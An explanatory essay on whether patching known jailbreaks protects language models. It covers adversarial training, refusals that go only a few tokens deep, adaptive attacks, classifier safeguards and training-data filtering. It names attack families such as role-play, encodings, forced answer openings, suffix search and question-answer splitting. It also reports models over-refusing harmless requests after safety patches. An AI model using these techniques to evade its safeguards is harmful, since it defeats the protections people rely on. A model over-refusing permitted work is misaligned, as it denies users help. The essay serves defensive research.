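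Part of this improvement came with more refusals of harmless requests. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Astra refused 82.9% of the biological requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute found that progress outside biology had been much more limited, and that basic jailbreaks anyone could look up worked on some recent systems. It also found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break. In one of its comparisons, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, and the institute attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their defences. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to Davies. In the test behind *Introducing the AI Security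 Leaderboard*, the cheapest universal jailbreak cost only about $58.

Patches that only delay attackers can still be worthwhile if defenders use the delay. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between learning that AI can do something dangerous and when malicious people can easily get it to do so. In its report on testing up to late 2025, the institute put the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones at four to eight months. Good safeguards on the leading closed models can give governments and other defenders roughly that long to prepare, but after that attackers may be able to use an open model instead of jailbreaking a closed one.

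## Does training a model against known attacks protect it from new ones?

Training a model against one kind of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. Anthropic apparently trained Claude v1.3, released in April 2023, to refuse harmful role-play. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried 30 jailbreak methods on that model and two of OpenAI's. Role-play never worked on Claude, although one public role-play prompt got GPT-4 to comply with 75% of the harmful requests. Claude also refused a harmless request phrased as role-play. But for each of the 32 harmful requests in the main test, at least one other method worked on Claude.

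### Why the training covers so little

Wei and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that developers train a chatbot with competing aims, which are to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or producing an unlikely continuation. The conflict comes from what developers reward, so a larger model trained in the same way would still have it. When Wei and colleagues reworded two of their attacks to remove the conflict, the attacks hardly ever worked.

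The other explanation is that a model learns its abilities from an enormous variety of text, but safety fine-tuning teaches it to refuse using a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand and answer a request in an unusual form because nobody trained it to refuse requests in that form.

More capable models can widen this gap. GPT-3.5 could not read requests in a certain encoding, so attacks that used it failed. GPT-4 could read them and sometimes answered. Role-play attacks, however, worked better on GPT-3.5, so the more capable model was more vulnerable to some attacks and less vulnerable to others. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, since a classifier that cannot read an encoding cannot flag harmful requests written in it.

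They could test the companies' models only from outside, so their evidence for both causes is indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives some evidence for the gap in coverage, reporting that attack techniques a model resists separately can succeed when combined.

If both explanations are right, training on more known jailbreaks helps only to a limited extent. It extends safety fine-tuning to attacks that closely resemble those examples, but it does not remove the conflict between helping and refusing.

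### Refusals that go only a few words deep

Even where safety fine-tuning covers a request, its effect can be shallow. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared open models from Meta and Google with versions that had no safety training. Their answers to harmful requests differed mostly in the first few tokens (words or parts of words). Meta's safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of these answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

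Those opening words account for much of a model's safety. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made the same model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A model that has learned little more than how to open a refusal can therefore look safe in ordinary tests.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first word multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first word. Suppose training lowers the probability of the first word to 0.1% but leaves the probability of the rest at 90%. The model then gives the harmful answer 0.09% of the time, yet an attack that makes it produce the first word still succeeds 90% of the time.

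Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People rarely write example answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. And if a model always opens with a refusal, its trainers never see what it would have written after a different opening, so they never penalise it.

Qi and colleagues therefore made 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. They trained Llama 2 on these, along with harmless requests to keep it useful, and then ran three families of attack against it. The ranges in the table cover different versions of an attack or different sets of requests.

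| Attack family | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the opening of the answer | 42–57% | 3–5% |
| Automated search for a suffix | 37–66% | 18–19% |
| Changing the model's sampling settings | 55–84% | 1–11% |

The new examples resembled only the attacks that supply an opening, so the protection did carry over to the suffix search and the changed settings. A standard measure of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the suffix search still worked nearly a fifth of the time, and an adaptive attacker might have done better than these standard versions of the attacks.

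Other work suggests that safety training can affect more of a model's answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as much as a standard method did, and the effect lasted well into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state becomes easier to recognise as harmful the longer a harmful answer goes on. The information needed for a late refusal therefore seems to be present even when the model does not refuse.

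### Training against the worst attack

Adversarial training searches for attacks during training instead of relying on those that somebody has already written down. Let *θ* be the model's settings, *A* the set of possible attacks, and *L* a measure of how badly the model does. The aim is to find

min_*θ* Σ_*x* max_{*a* ∈ *A*} *L*(*θ*, *a*(*x*)),

where *a*(*x*) is the request *x* after attack *a* has changed it. For each request, the maximum picks out the attack that does most damage to the current model. The minimum then picks the settings that keep this worst damage as low as possible. In practice developers alternate between searching and adjusting, because a change that stops the strongest attack usually makes some other attack the strongest.

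Training on a fixed list of attacks replaces *A* with that list. The made-up success rates below are for three versions of a model whose developer knows about only two of the attacks.

| | Known attack | Another known attack | Unknown attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Version 2 | 5% | 4% | 90% |
| Version 3 | 20% | 25% | 30% |

Version 3 is the best choice overall, because no attack succeeds against it more than 30% of the time. A developer who judges only by the known attacks would instead release version 2, against which the most successful of these works 5% of the time. Attackers who find the unknown attack would then succeed 90% of the time.

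Training a model against a list of known attacks can fail to protect it even from new attacks in the same family. For example, reworded role-play prompts got past OpenAI's November 2023 update.

The strongest attack is also much harder to find for text than for images. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that simple automated searches find strong attacks on image classifiers with little compute, but automated searches for jailbreaks are slow, and skilled people often do better. OpenAI's automated attacker for its Atlas browser agent comes closer to finding the strongest attack than a list of known attacks does, but OpenAI can train the agent only against what that attacker finds.

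### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers ran into these problems with image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, several years before anyone was jailbreaking chatbots. An attacker alters a picture slightly so that the program mislabels it.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested classifiers on small photographs in ten categories. A classifier trained against slight changes to every pixel classified 71.0% of them correctly under that attack. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between those changes and larger ones concentrated on a few pixels.

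Training a classifier on both kinds of change raised its accuracy under attack to 61.1%, a large improvement. But two specialised classifiers each reached at least 66.2% against their own kind of attack, so a single classifier could have reached 66.2% if the two kinds of protection didn't conflict.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In their example, a classifier must decide whether the answer is +1 or −1. It has one strong clue, which usually equals the answer, and many weak clues that lean very slightly towards it. If there are 10,000 weak clues, which average 0.02 when the answer is +1 and −0.02 when it is −1, their sum will be around 200 or −200.

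An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.04 can move that sum from 200 to −200, but hardly affects the strong clue. An attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can flip the strong clue from +1 to −1, but can only lower the sum from 200 to 198. Relying on the strong clue therefore protects against small, widespread changes, and relying on the sum protects against concentrated ones. No classifier for this problem can average better than the 50% accuracy of guessing across the two attacks.

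Real pictures are not built like this, and the loss in the experiment was only about five percentage points. But training against two types of attack does not necessarily protect a model from mixtures of them. In the experiments, a classifier trained against both small pixel changes and rotations was right 65.7% of the time when the attacker had to pick one of them, and 56.0% when the attacker could blend them.

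In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers against small changes to every pixel, of increasing strength, and tested them on attacks not used in training, such as simulated fog and snow. The first column of figures below shows ordinary accuracy. The others show scores on which 100 is roughly what training directly against an attack can achieve.

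| Strength of training | Unaltered pictures | Attack used in training | Six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Strong | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| Strongest | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training against one attack tripled the classifier's score on attacks it had not been trained on, so the protection carried over to some extent. Further training kept improving its resistance to that one attack but lowered its scores on everything else, including ordinary pictures. A developer who tested it only on that attack would have missed the decline.

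Training against changes limited by their overall size, instead of their size at each pixel, raised the score on unforeseen attacks to 50.7. Combining both kinds of training took twice the computing power and raised the score only to 50.9. Kang and colleagues also found that training on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, without any attacks, raised another classifier's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

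Jailbreaking is probably harder to defend against than the attacks in these experiments. Those attackers could make only limited changes to a picture, while someone jailbreaking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models, including three that trained models on known attacks. Adaptive attackers got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them had reported almost no successful attacks.

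Testing a model on a fixed list of attacks can therefore show that it is insecure but not that it is secure, because the best attack on the list may be less successful than the best attack there is. A model that does well may be secure, or it may only have learned to recognise that sort of prompt, especially if the developer trained it on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues add that attackers can always invent new attacks, so the attacks a model faces in use will differ from those in any test set.

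A fairer test would give attackers the details of the defence and let them change their methods until they succeed or give up. The UK AI Security Institute and private red-teaming companies tested GPT-6 Astra more like this, which is one reason to take their results more seriously than a refusal rate on old jailbreaks.

But Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so some of the twelve defences may still have made attacks take considerably more effort.

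### Evidence that protection can carry over

The most encouraging recent result comes from Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*. Their defence leaves the weights of five open models unchanged. It picks about a fifth of the attention heads, the components that let each word in a prompt draw on the words before it, and strengthens or weakens each one by an amount that depends on the prompt.

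One experiment used only 15 harmful requests and 15 harmless ones for training. None of the harmful requests contained a jailbreak. When tested on nine types of harmful prompt, the defended models rejected 96.44% on average.

One of the nine types in that average was plain harmful requests, which the defence had trained on, but leaving it out lowers the average only to about 96.1%. The models also rejected about 71% of the same prompts without the defence. The attacks' success rate therefore fell from roughly 29% to under 4%, which is still a big drop for a defence trained without any jailbreaks. Training on human-written jailbreaks alone produced an even higher rejection rate of 98.32%.

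The attackers in that test apparently did not adapt to the defence. Obidov and colleagues ran a separate test in which two automated methods searched for prompts that worked on the defended models. The models rejected 85.23% of the prompts, compared with about 59% without the defence. Attacks therefore succeeded about four times as often as in the nine-way test, but still much less often than without the defence. A DeepSeek model had the weakest result, rejecting only 71.49% of the prompts from one of the two methods.

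Even this adaptation was fairly mild. Both methods were standard ones aimed at the defended model, and no skilled person studied the defence to find a way round it. The five models were also much smaller than the ones that leading companies sell.

Still, the result is hard to explain if training can only teach a model to recognise particular attacks. Four of the five models already refused more than 90% of plain harmful requests, and the defence was trained on examples of the models' own refusals. It may have made those refusals easier to trigger, whatever form the request took. The deeper refusals that Qi and colleagues trained into Llama 2 fit the same pattern, since both methods strengthened something that several kinds of attack have to overcome.

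### What a patch can cost

A model that refuses everything is safe from jailbreaks, so a high rejection rate means little without a measure of what the model can still do. To provide a comparison for a new defence, Obidov and colleagues applied ordinary safety fine-tuning to five models, using 30 examples. The models rejected 96.14% of harmful prompts, almost the same as with the new defence, but they gave helpful answers to only 24.64% of harmless ones, down from about 99%. Four of the five also did no better than guessing on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Developers normally train on far more than 30 examples, so this result exaggerates the usual harm, but it shows that a hurried patch can make a model much less useful.

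AttentionSwitch avoided nearly all of this over-refusal. After training on plain requests alone, the models still answered 98.52% of harmless prompts. They refused 10.32% of prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about shooting in football, compared with about 8.6% before training.

Side effects can also occur mostly near what a developer repaired. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) looked for them after applying four methods that steer a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. They started from requests that each model had answered harmfully. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless prompts that shared its structure or its most alarming words. The table gives their results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google.

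| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |

AST and AdaSteer gave almost the same protection, but AST made the model refuse most of the harmless neighbours, while AdaSteer left it answering 86.7% of them, so a good part of the damage was avoidable. CAST lowered the score on the general test by only half a percentage point, but it lowered the share of harmless neighbours answered by 22 points. A developer who checked only the general test would have thought the patch did almost no damage. AlphaSteer did little damage to the model's handling of the neighbours but lowered its general knowledge score by ten points.

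The patched models also varied in why they refused harmless questions. Some reacted to alarming words, and others to the form of the question even after the harmful content had been removed. Canesse and colleagues leave open how these losses add up over many repairs, which is what a company that patches one jailbreak after another would most need to know.

Later training can also unintentionally weaken a model's protection. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to summarise conversations using only harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the share to 15.4%, while training it on school mathematics raised it only to 3.3%.

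Limiting how far the new training changed the first few words of an answer prevented most of this. With that limit, the model complied with 3.2% of harmful requests after learning to summarise, and it summarised almost as well as before. In the same experiment, the rate for Google's Gemma rose only from 1.8% to at most 2.9%, even without the limit. Because the same harmless training made old attacks work again in one model but not the other, developers have to rerun those attacks after every update, and a fixed list works well for that.

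## Can finding and repairing attacks ever exhaust the supply?

A developer that keeps finding attacks, repairing them and rerunning the old ones might eventually have none left to find. Majumdar and Chavan prove that this will happen if the attack surface is finite and unchanging and three conditions hold:

- while an attack is open, every round of testing has at least some minimum chance of finding it;
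- the developer's repair works for every attack that testing finds;
- later updates preserve earlier repairs.

They also put a limit on how long it takes. Let *N* be the number of attacks and ε the minimum chance that a round of testing finds a particular open attack. That attack survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*t*. The chance that at least one of the *N* attacks survives can't exceed their separate chances added together, so the chance that the job is unfinished after *t* rounds is at most

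*N*(1 − ε)^*t*.

With 1,000 attacks and an ε of 1%, it takes about 1,150 rounds to bring this limit down to 1%. Raising the number of attacks to a million increases that to only about 1,830 rounds, while lowering ε to 0.1% increases it to about 11,500. A few attacks that testers rarely find can therefore delay completion more than a large number that they find easily.

Testers also have to keep looking. Suppose the chance of finding some attack is 10% in the first round and then halves every round, because the team is moving on to other work. The team then has about an 81% chance of never finding the attack. If the chance shrinks more slowly, to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, the team will eventually find it. Different methods can make up for each other's blind spots, as long as testers keep looking for each attack with at least one method that can find it.

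The condition about repairs is hard to meet for language models, because the same attack may fail on one try and succeed on the next. If an attack still succeeds once in every 50 tries after a repair, the faulty repair will pass a single retest 98% of the time.

### When the surface keeps growing

The attack surface of an AI system keeps changing as developers allow longer conversations and add tools. Suppose that a new attack becomes possible every week and the developer repairs each one a week later. Attackers then always have one to use. Majumdar and Chavan prove more generally that if every attack remains discoverable once it becomes possible, the developer will eventually close each one for good, but there may never be a time when all of them are closed.

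The paper reconciles its result with Vassilev's proof that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack by noting that every version of a defence can have a hole even if every hole is eventually closed.

For anyone deciding whether to release a model, the number of attacks open now is more important than whether the developer will eventually close each one. If *k* new attacks appear every week and the developer finds and repairs each open one with probability ε per week, the number open settles at about *k*/ε. With two new attacks a week and an ε of 10%, about 20 would be open at any time. The developer could halve that number by finding attacks twice as fast or by introducing new ones half as fast.

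### One repair for a whole family

So far each repair has closed a single attack. Closing a whole attack family at once makes an enormous difference. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each test tries one of them at random, including those the developer has already repaired. The first test is certain to hit an open attack. When 500 are left, it takes two tests on average to hit one, and the last one takes 1,000. The expected total is

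1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 tests.

The first 500 attacks take only about 693 of those tests, while the last 100 take about 5,187.

Now suppose the attacks form 20 families of 50, and repairing any one attack closes its family. By the same reasoning, the developer needs

20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 72 tests.

The repairs don't have to be perfect. If each one closes its family of attacks only half the time, and a failed repair does no damage, the total doubles to about 144.

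Rare families are a bigger problem. If one of the 20 families appears in only one test in 10,000, the developer will need an average of 10,000 tests to find it, which is longer than it takes to repair all 1,000 attacks one at a time in the first example.

Much of the disagreement over whether to target the weakest point or the whole attack surface therefore depends on how many families of attacks there are. If there are only a few, a developer who fixes the weaknesses attackers are currently using will cover most of the surface fairly soon.

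### Do jailbreaks form families?

Timm and colleagues could build more than 100 million jailbreaks from 67 parts. If each discovery let the developer disable one part at random, along with every jailbreak that used it, about 320 discoveries would be enough to disable all 67 parts, compared with about 1.9 billion to repair the jailbreaks individually. But nobody has shown that developers can disable parts this way, and combinations of techniques sometimes work on models that resist each technique separately. Attackers can also invent new parts.

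*Rapid Response* was an early test of whether one repair can close a family. The researchers used six jailbreak strategies against three models, each with a safeguard classifier that checked prompts. The defender saw as little as one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers compared five ways of using this material:

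- retraining the safeguard classifier on it;
- writing text-matching rules that block similar prompts;
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts;
- showing the safeguard classifier the five most similar examples each time it checks a prompt;
- adding text to the user's prompt to counteract the attack.

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example per strategy, it reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for altered versions the defender had not seen. The text-matching rules reduced the success rate of familiar kinds of attack more than 15-fold, but lost much more of their effect when the attacks changed.

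Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks got past the retrained classifier across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when it had the full set. With the full set, the classifier also blocked hardly any more harmless requests than before retraining, though this may be partly because the harmless requests in training and testing came from the same collection.

So one repair can block most attacks in a family, at least when the variants stay fairly close to the original. The researchers made the variants themselves and did not design them to beat the retrained classifier. They warn that attackers who know how the system responds might find ways to exploit it. They also think rapid repair may not be enough on its own where a single answer could cause great harm.

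*Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since adopted the method in its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to some of its more capable models. The paper also shows that attackers can corrupt the repair process. The coverage theorems assume this doesn't happen.

Research on models' internal workings is mixed. Some researchers have found that most attack methods suppress the same internal signal, which helps a model recognise harmful requests. Training models to refuse even without that signal made them much more resistant to several kinds of attack. This is what one would expect if many apparently different jailbreaks belonged to one very large family. But *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) found that different attack methods exploit different features of a prompt. Both findings could be true if the methods start differently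 but end up suppressing the same signal. A repair near the end of that process would then cover more attacks than one near the beginning.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a defence that simulates the internal state of a jailbroken model without using any jailbreaks, so it doesn't need a list of attack families.

### Do software flaws run out?

Security researchers have argued about this question for ordinary software for more than twenty years. If a program has a vast number of flaws and people find them more or less at random, repairing one barely reduces the number left for attackers. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla argued that the data could not rule this out. The rate at which people found flaws in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, did not clearly decline as the systems aged. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered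 the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even an analysis biased towards finding a decline suggested that finding half the flaws would take about two and a half years.

This was a serious problem because publishing a repair also reveals the flaw to attackers, and many users are slow to install updates. Suppose the attacks that follow publication do 10 units of damage, while criminals who found the flaw themselves and exploited it in secret would do 12. If keeping quiet does no damage unless criminals rediscover the flaw, publishing is better only when the chance of rediscovery is above 83%. That chance is close to zero if the supply of flaws is practically endless.

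Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, did find a decline. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and traced each flaw to the version that introduced it. Of the flaws already present at the start, people reported 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study period and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimated with a statistical model that people had found 67.6% of these older flaws, which would leave about 40. Progress was slow, and finding the first half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years.

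The records don't show how much effort went into the search, so fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. New code was also adding flaws, and accounted for 53 of the 140 reported during the study. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable over time, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. The supply of old flaws can apparently shrink, even if developers never find them all.

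### When AI systems do the searching

In those studies, people did most of the searching, and skilled people were scarce. In April 2026, Mozilla released fixes for 271 Firefox flaws that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

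Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. It argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw that automated tools would miss. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that a person could find and the model could not. If machines can cheaply find every flaw that skilled people can, spending months on a search gives attackers much less of an advantage.

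Six months later, many flaws still needed fixing. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 security fixes in the Firefox version released in late October. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its GPT-6 Cyber model found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws and suggested repairs. The Taiwanese journalist 何 writes in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (2026) that Firefox's team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security repairs, up from about 10% a year earlier, and that Google Chrome fixed a record 429 flaws in June.

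These figures don't prove Mozilla wrong. A better tool finds flaws that earlier ones had almost no chance of finding, so the count can rise for a while even as the supply shrinks. Firefox also gains new code with each release. More convincing evidence of depletion would be several strong searches in a row that each found fewer flaws in the same code.

Some of the new discoveries are serious. Google's analysis found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely, as Kovacs reported in *Google* (2026). *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from the internet security non-profit ISRG, says that many AI-written reports to open-source projects were worthless in 2025, but that most now point to a real bug, though they often misjudge how serious it is. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

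A bulk search also helps only if the repairs are complete. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent repair each of 101 known flaws in real software and another attack the repaired program. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different exploit for the same flaw after the repair had blocked the first. When the repairing agent had to block these exploits as well, its final patches stopped 84.7% of a separate set of exploits, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt at repair. Human developers had missed variants too. They later closed 14 of the gaps that the tests exposed in their official fixes, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. A repair may leave related exploits open even when the flaw is in a few lines of readable code.

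### Where the comparison with software fails

Mozilla believes Firefox's defects are finite because people designed the browser in modules so they could reason about its correctness. Nobody designed a language model's weights that way. Mozilla also warns that ordinary software could lose this property if AI writes code people can't follow.

OpenBSD also changed slowly. At least 61% of its code was the same after 7.5 years, so an early repair was usually still useful at the end. AI companies replace their models much faster than that. They can keep their safeguard classifiers and their lists of old attacks, but a new model may have weaknesses that the old one didn't.

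Even counting flaws is harder in chatbots than in conventional software. A tester can usually run a software exploit and see whether it works, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Majumdar and Chavan therefore recommend recording which policy an answer broke and what the developer wanted the chatbot to do instead, so that a company can't claim to have fixed a failure by relabelling it.

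Machines also had not caught up with skilled people at finding jailbreaks by mid-2026, and Mozilla's optimism depends on their doing so. The UK AI Security Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's huge automated search.

AI developers who run their own models can avoid one problem with software repairs, though, which is that attackers can learn from published fixes. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open model, GLM 5.3, turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each before users had received the updates. A company that runs its own model can update it for everyone at once and needn't publish the repair. This removes most of the harm that worried Rescorla, who accepted that finding flaws might be worthwhile if developers could fix them without revealing them.

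Developers could also estimate the size of the supply by having two red teams attack the same model without sharing their results. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. Suppose one team finds 40 attack families, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If its 30 families are also 30% of all the families, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams have found 58 of them. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy families first.

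## Can the attack surface be reduced instead of defended point by point?

A repair stops one attack or, at best, one family of attacks. A defender can sometimes do better by putting an obstacle where many attacks have to pass, or by removing what the attackers want.

### Steps that attacks share

The chatbot's attack vectors each took one step, but many attacks take several. Someone who wants forbidden instructions may have to get the model to answer and then get the answer past a classifier. The effort an attack requires is the sum of the effort for each step, and an attacker who knows how much each step requires takes the path with the least total effort.

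Suppose three attack routes take 1, 3 and 4 hours, and all of them end in the same 2-hour step, so the complete attacks take 3, 5 and 6 hours. The defender wants every attack to take at least 7 hours, and each unit of work adds an hour to one step. Strengthening the shared step takes four units, because raising it from 2 hours to 6 makes the attacks take 7, 9 and 10 hours. Strengthening the separate routes instead takes seven units, four on the 1-hour route, two on the 3-hour route and one on the 4-hour route.

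Hardening the shared step saves nothing until the minimum reaches 5 hours, because only one route needs work before then and either method takes one unit per hour added. It saves effort after that, when levelling would have to raise two routes together and then three. If the shared step took two units per hour to harden, the job would take eight units, and hardening the routes separately would take fewer.

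But work on the shared step also protects against routes the defender doesn't know about. If somebody discovers a half-hour route, the complete attack takes 6.5 hours after four units of work on the shared step, but only 2.5 hours after seven units on the three known routes.

In practice, attempts can fail, and attackers then switch routes. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) analyses such attackers mathematically. In one of its examples, expressed here in hours, an attacker can take a route that is sure to succeed in 2.5 hours or spend an hour on a step that opens 20 further options. Each option takes six minutes and works 10% of the time. Judged separately, each of the 20 paths looks unattractive, since it takes 1.1 hours, including the opening step, for a 10% chance of success. But the attacker needs to take the opening step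 only once, and then has about an 88% chance of succeeding within two more hours. In the paper's model, where success is worth less the longer it takes, the attacker does more than twice as well with the 20 options as with the sure route. A defender who assessed the 20 paths one by one would have left the opening step undefended.

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the security researcher Jaap-Henk Hoepman objects to the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. He argues that a well-designed system does not fail when one part does. A burglar who gets past the weakest lock in a house may still have to deal with an alarm. If a criminal clones a smart card that holds money, an operator who records every transaction can notice the same card number in two distant places and block it.

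Hoepman is right about individual parts, but the weakest-link rule still holds for complete attack routes. In the house example, the burglar's easiest route is through the weakest lock and past the alarm, and Hoepman also measures the house's security by that route. The smart card example also depends on harm building up through repeated use, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who needs only one set of instructions.

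### Classifiers that judge the content

Jailbreaks vary widely, but someone who wants instructions for a chemical weapon needs the model to output a usable version. Nearly all these attacks would therefore have to get past a safeguard classifier that checks the model's answers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built two classifiers to screen a model's prompts and answers. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model turned the list into training examples, which the researchers varied with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak methods. One classifier checks the prompt, and the other reassesses the answer after every token and stops it if it seems to be turning harmful.

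Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. An improved version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The evidence for its security, however, came from automated tests, in which it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

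*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two families of attacks that got past the old design. Both benefited from that design's separate checks on questions and answers, since an answer can look harmless when it is classified without the question. The attacks also made the model less capable, so an attacker who got through would often have received worse help. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

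The new design has one classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. To save money, a probe screens every conversation and passes on the suspicious ones. The probe is a very simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. The table shows the design at each stage. A serious weakness is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing overhead (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary requests refused |
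|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One check of both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less compute than earlier versions, adding only about 1% to what the model needs to run. Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate has fallen 87% since the first generation, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop came from recalibration, since a recalibrated version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

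The gain in security over the old design is probably real but less certain. If testers found weaknesses at random at the old design's rate, they would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The differences among the last three systems could easily be due to chance.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours of testing. The bounty hunters didn't find one for the previous system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. All these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers may work less well against hacking, where more of the requests are legitimate.

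### Removing what the attacker wants

A classifier can't protect a model that anyone can download and run without it. But the developer can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material, so that a successful jailbreak can't extract it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter first searched the training documents for suspicious terms. The stricter version discarded every document with those terms, which removed about 8% of the main training set. The more selective version used a small classifier to judge those documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

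The filtered models scored much lower on the biology questions in a standard test of weapons-related knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When they then tried to teach the models the missing material, the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Such training can consistently undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

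The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Other defences helped with this, but none that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with supplied information. Filtering is therefore most useful where the information is hard to find elsewhere.

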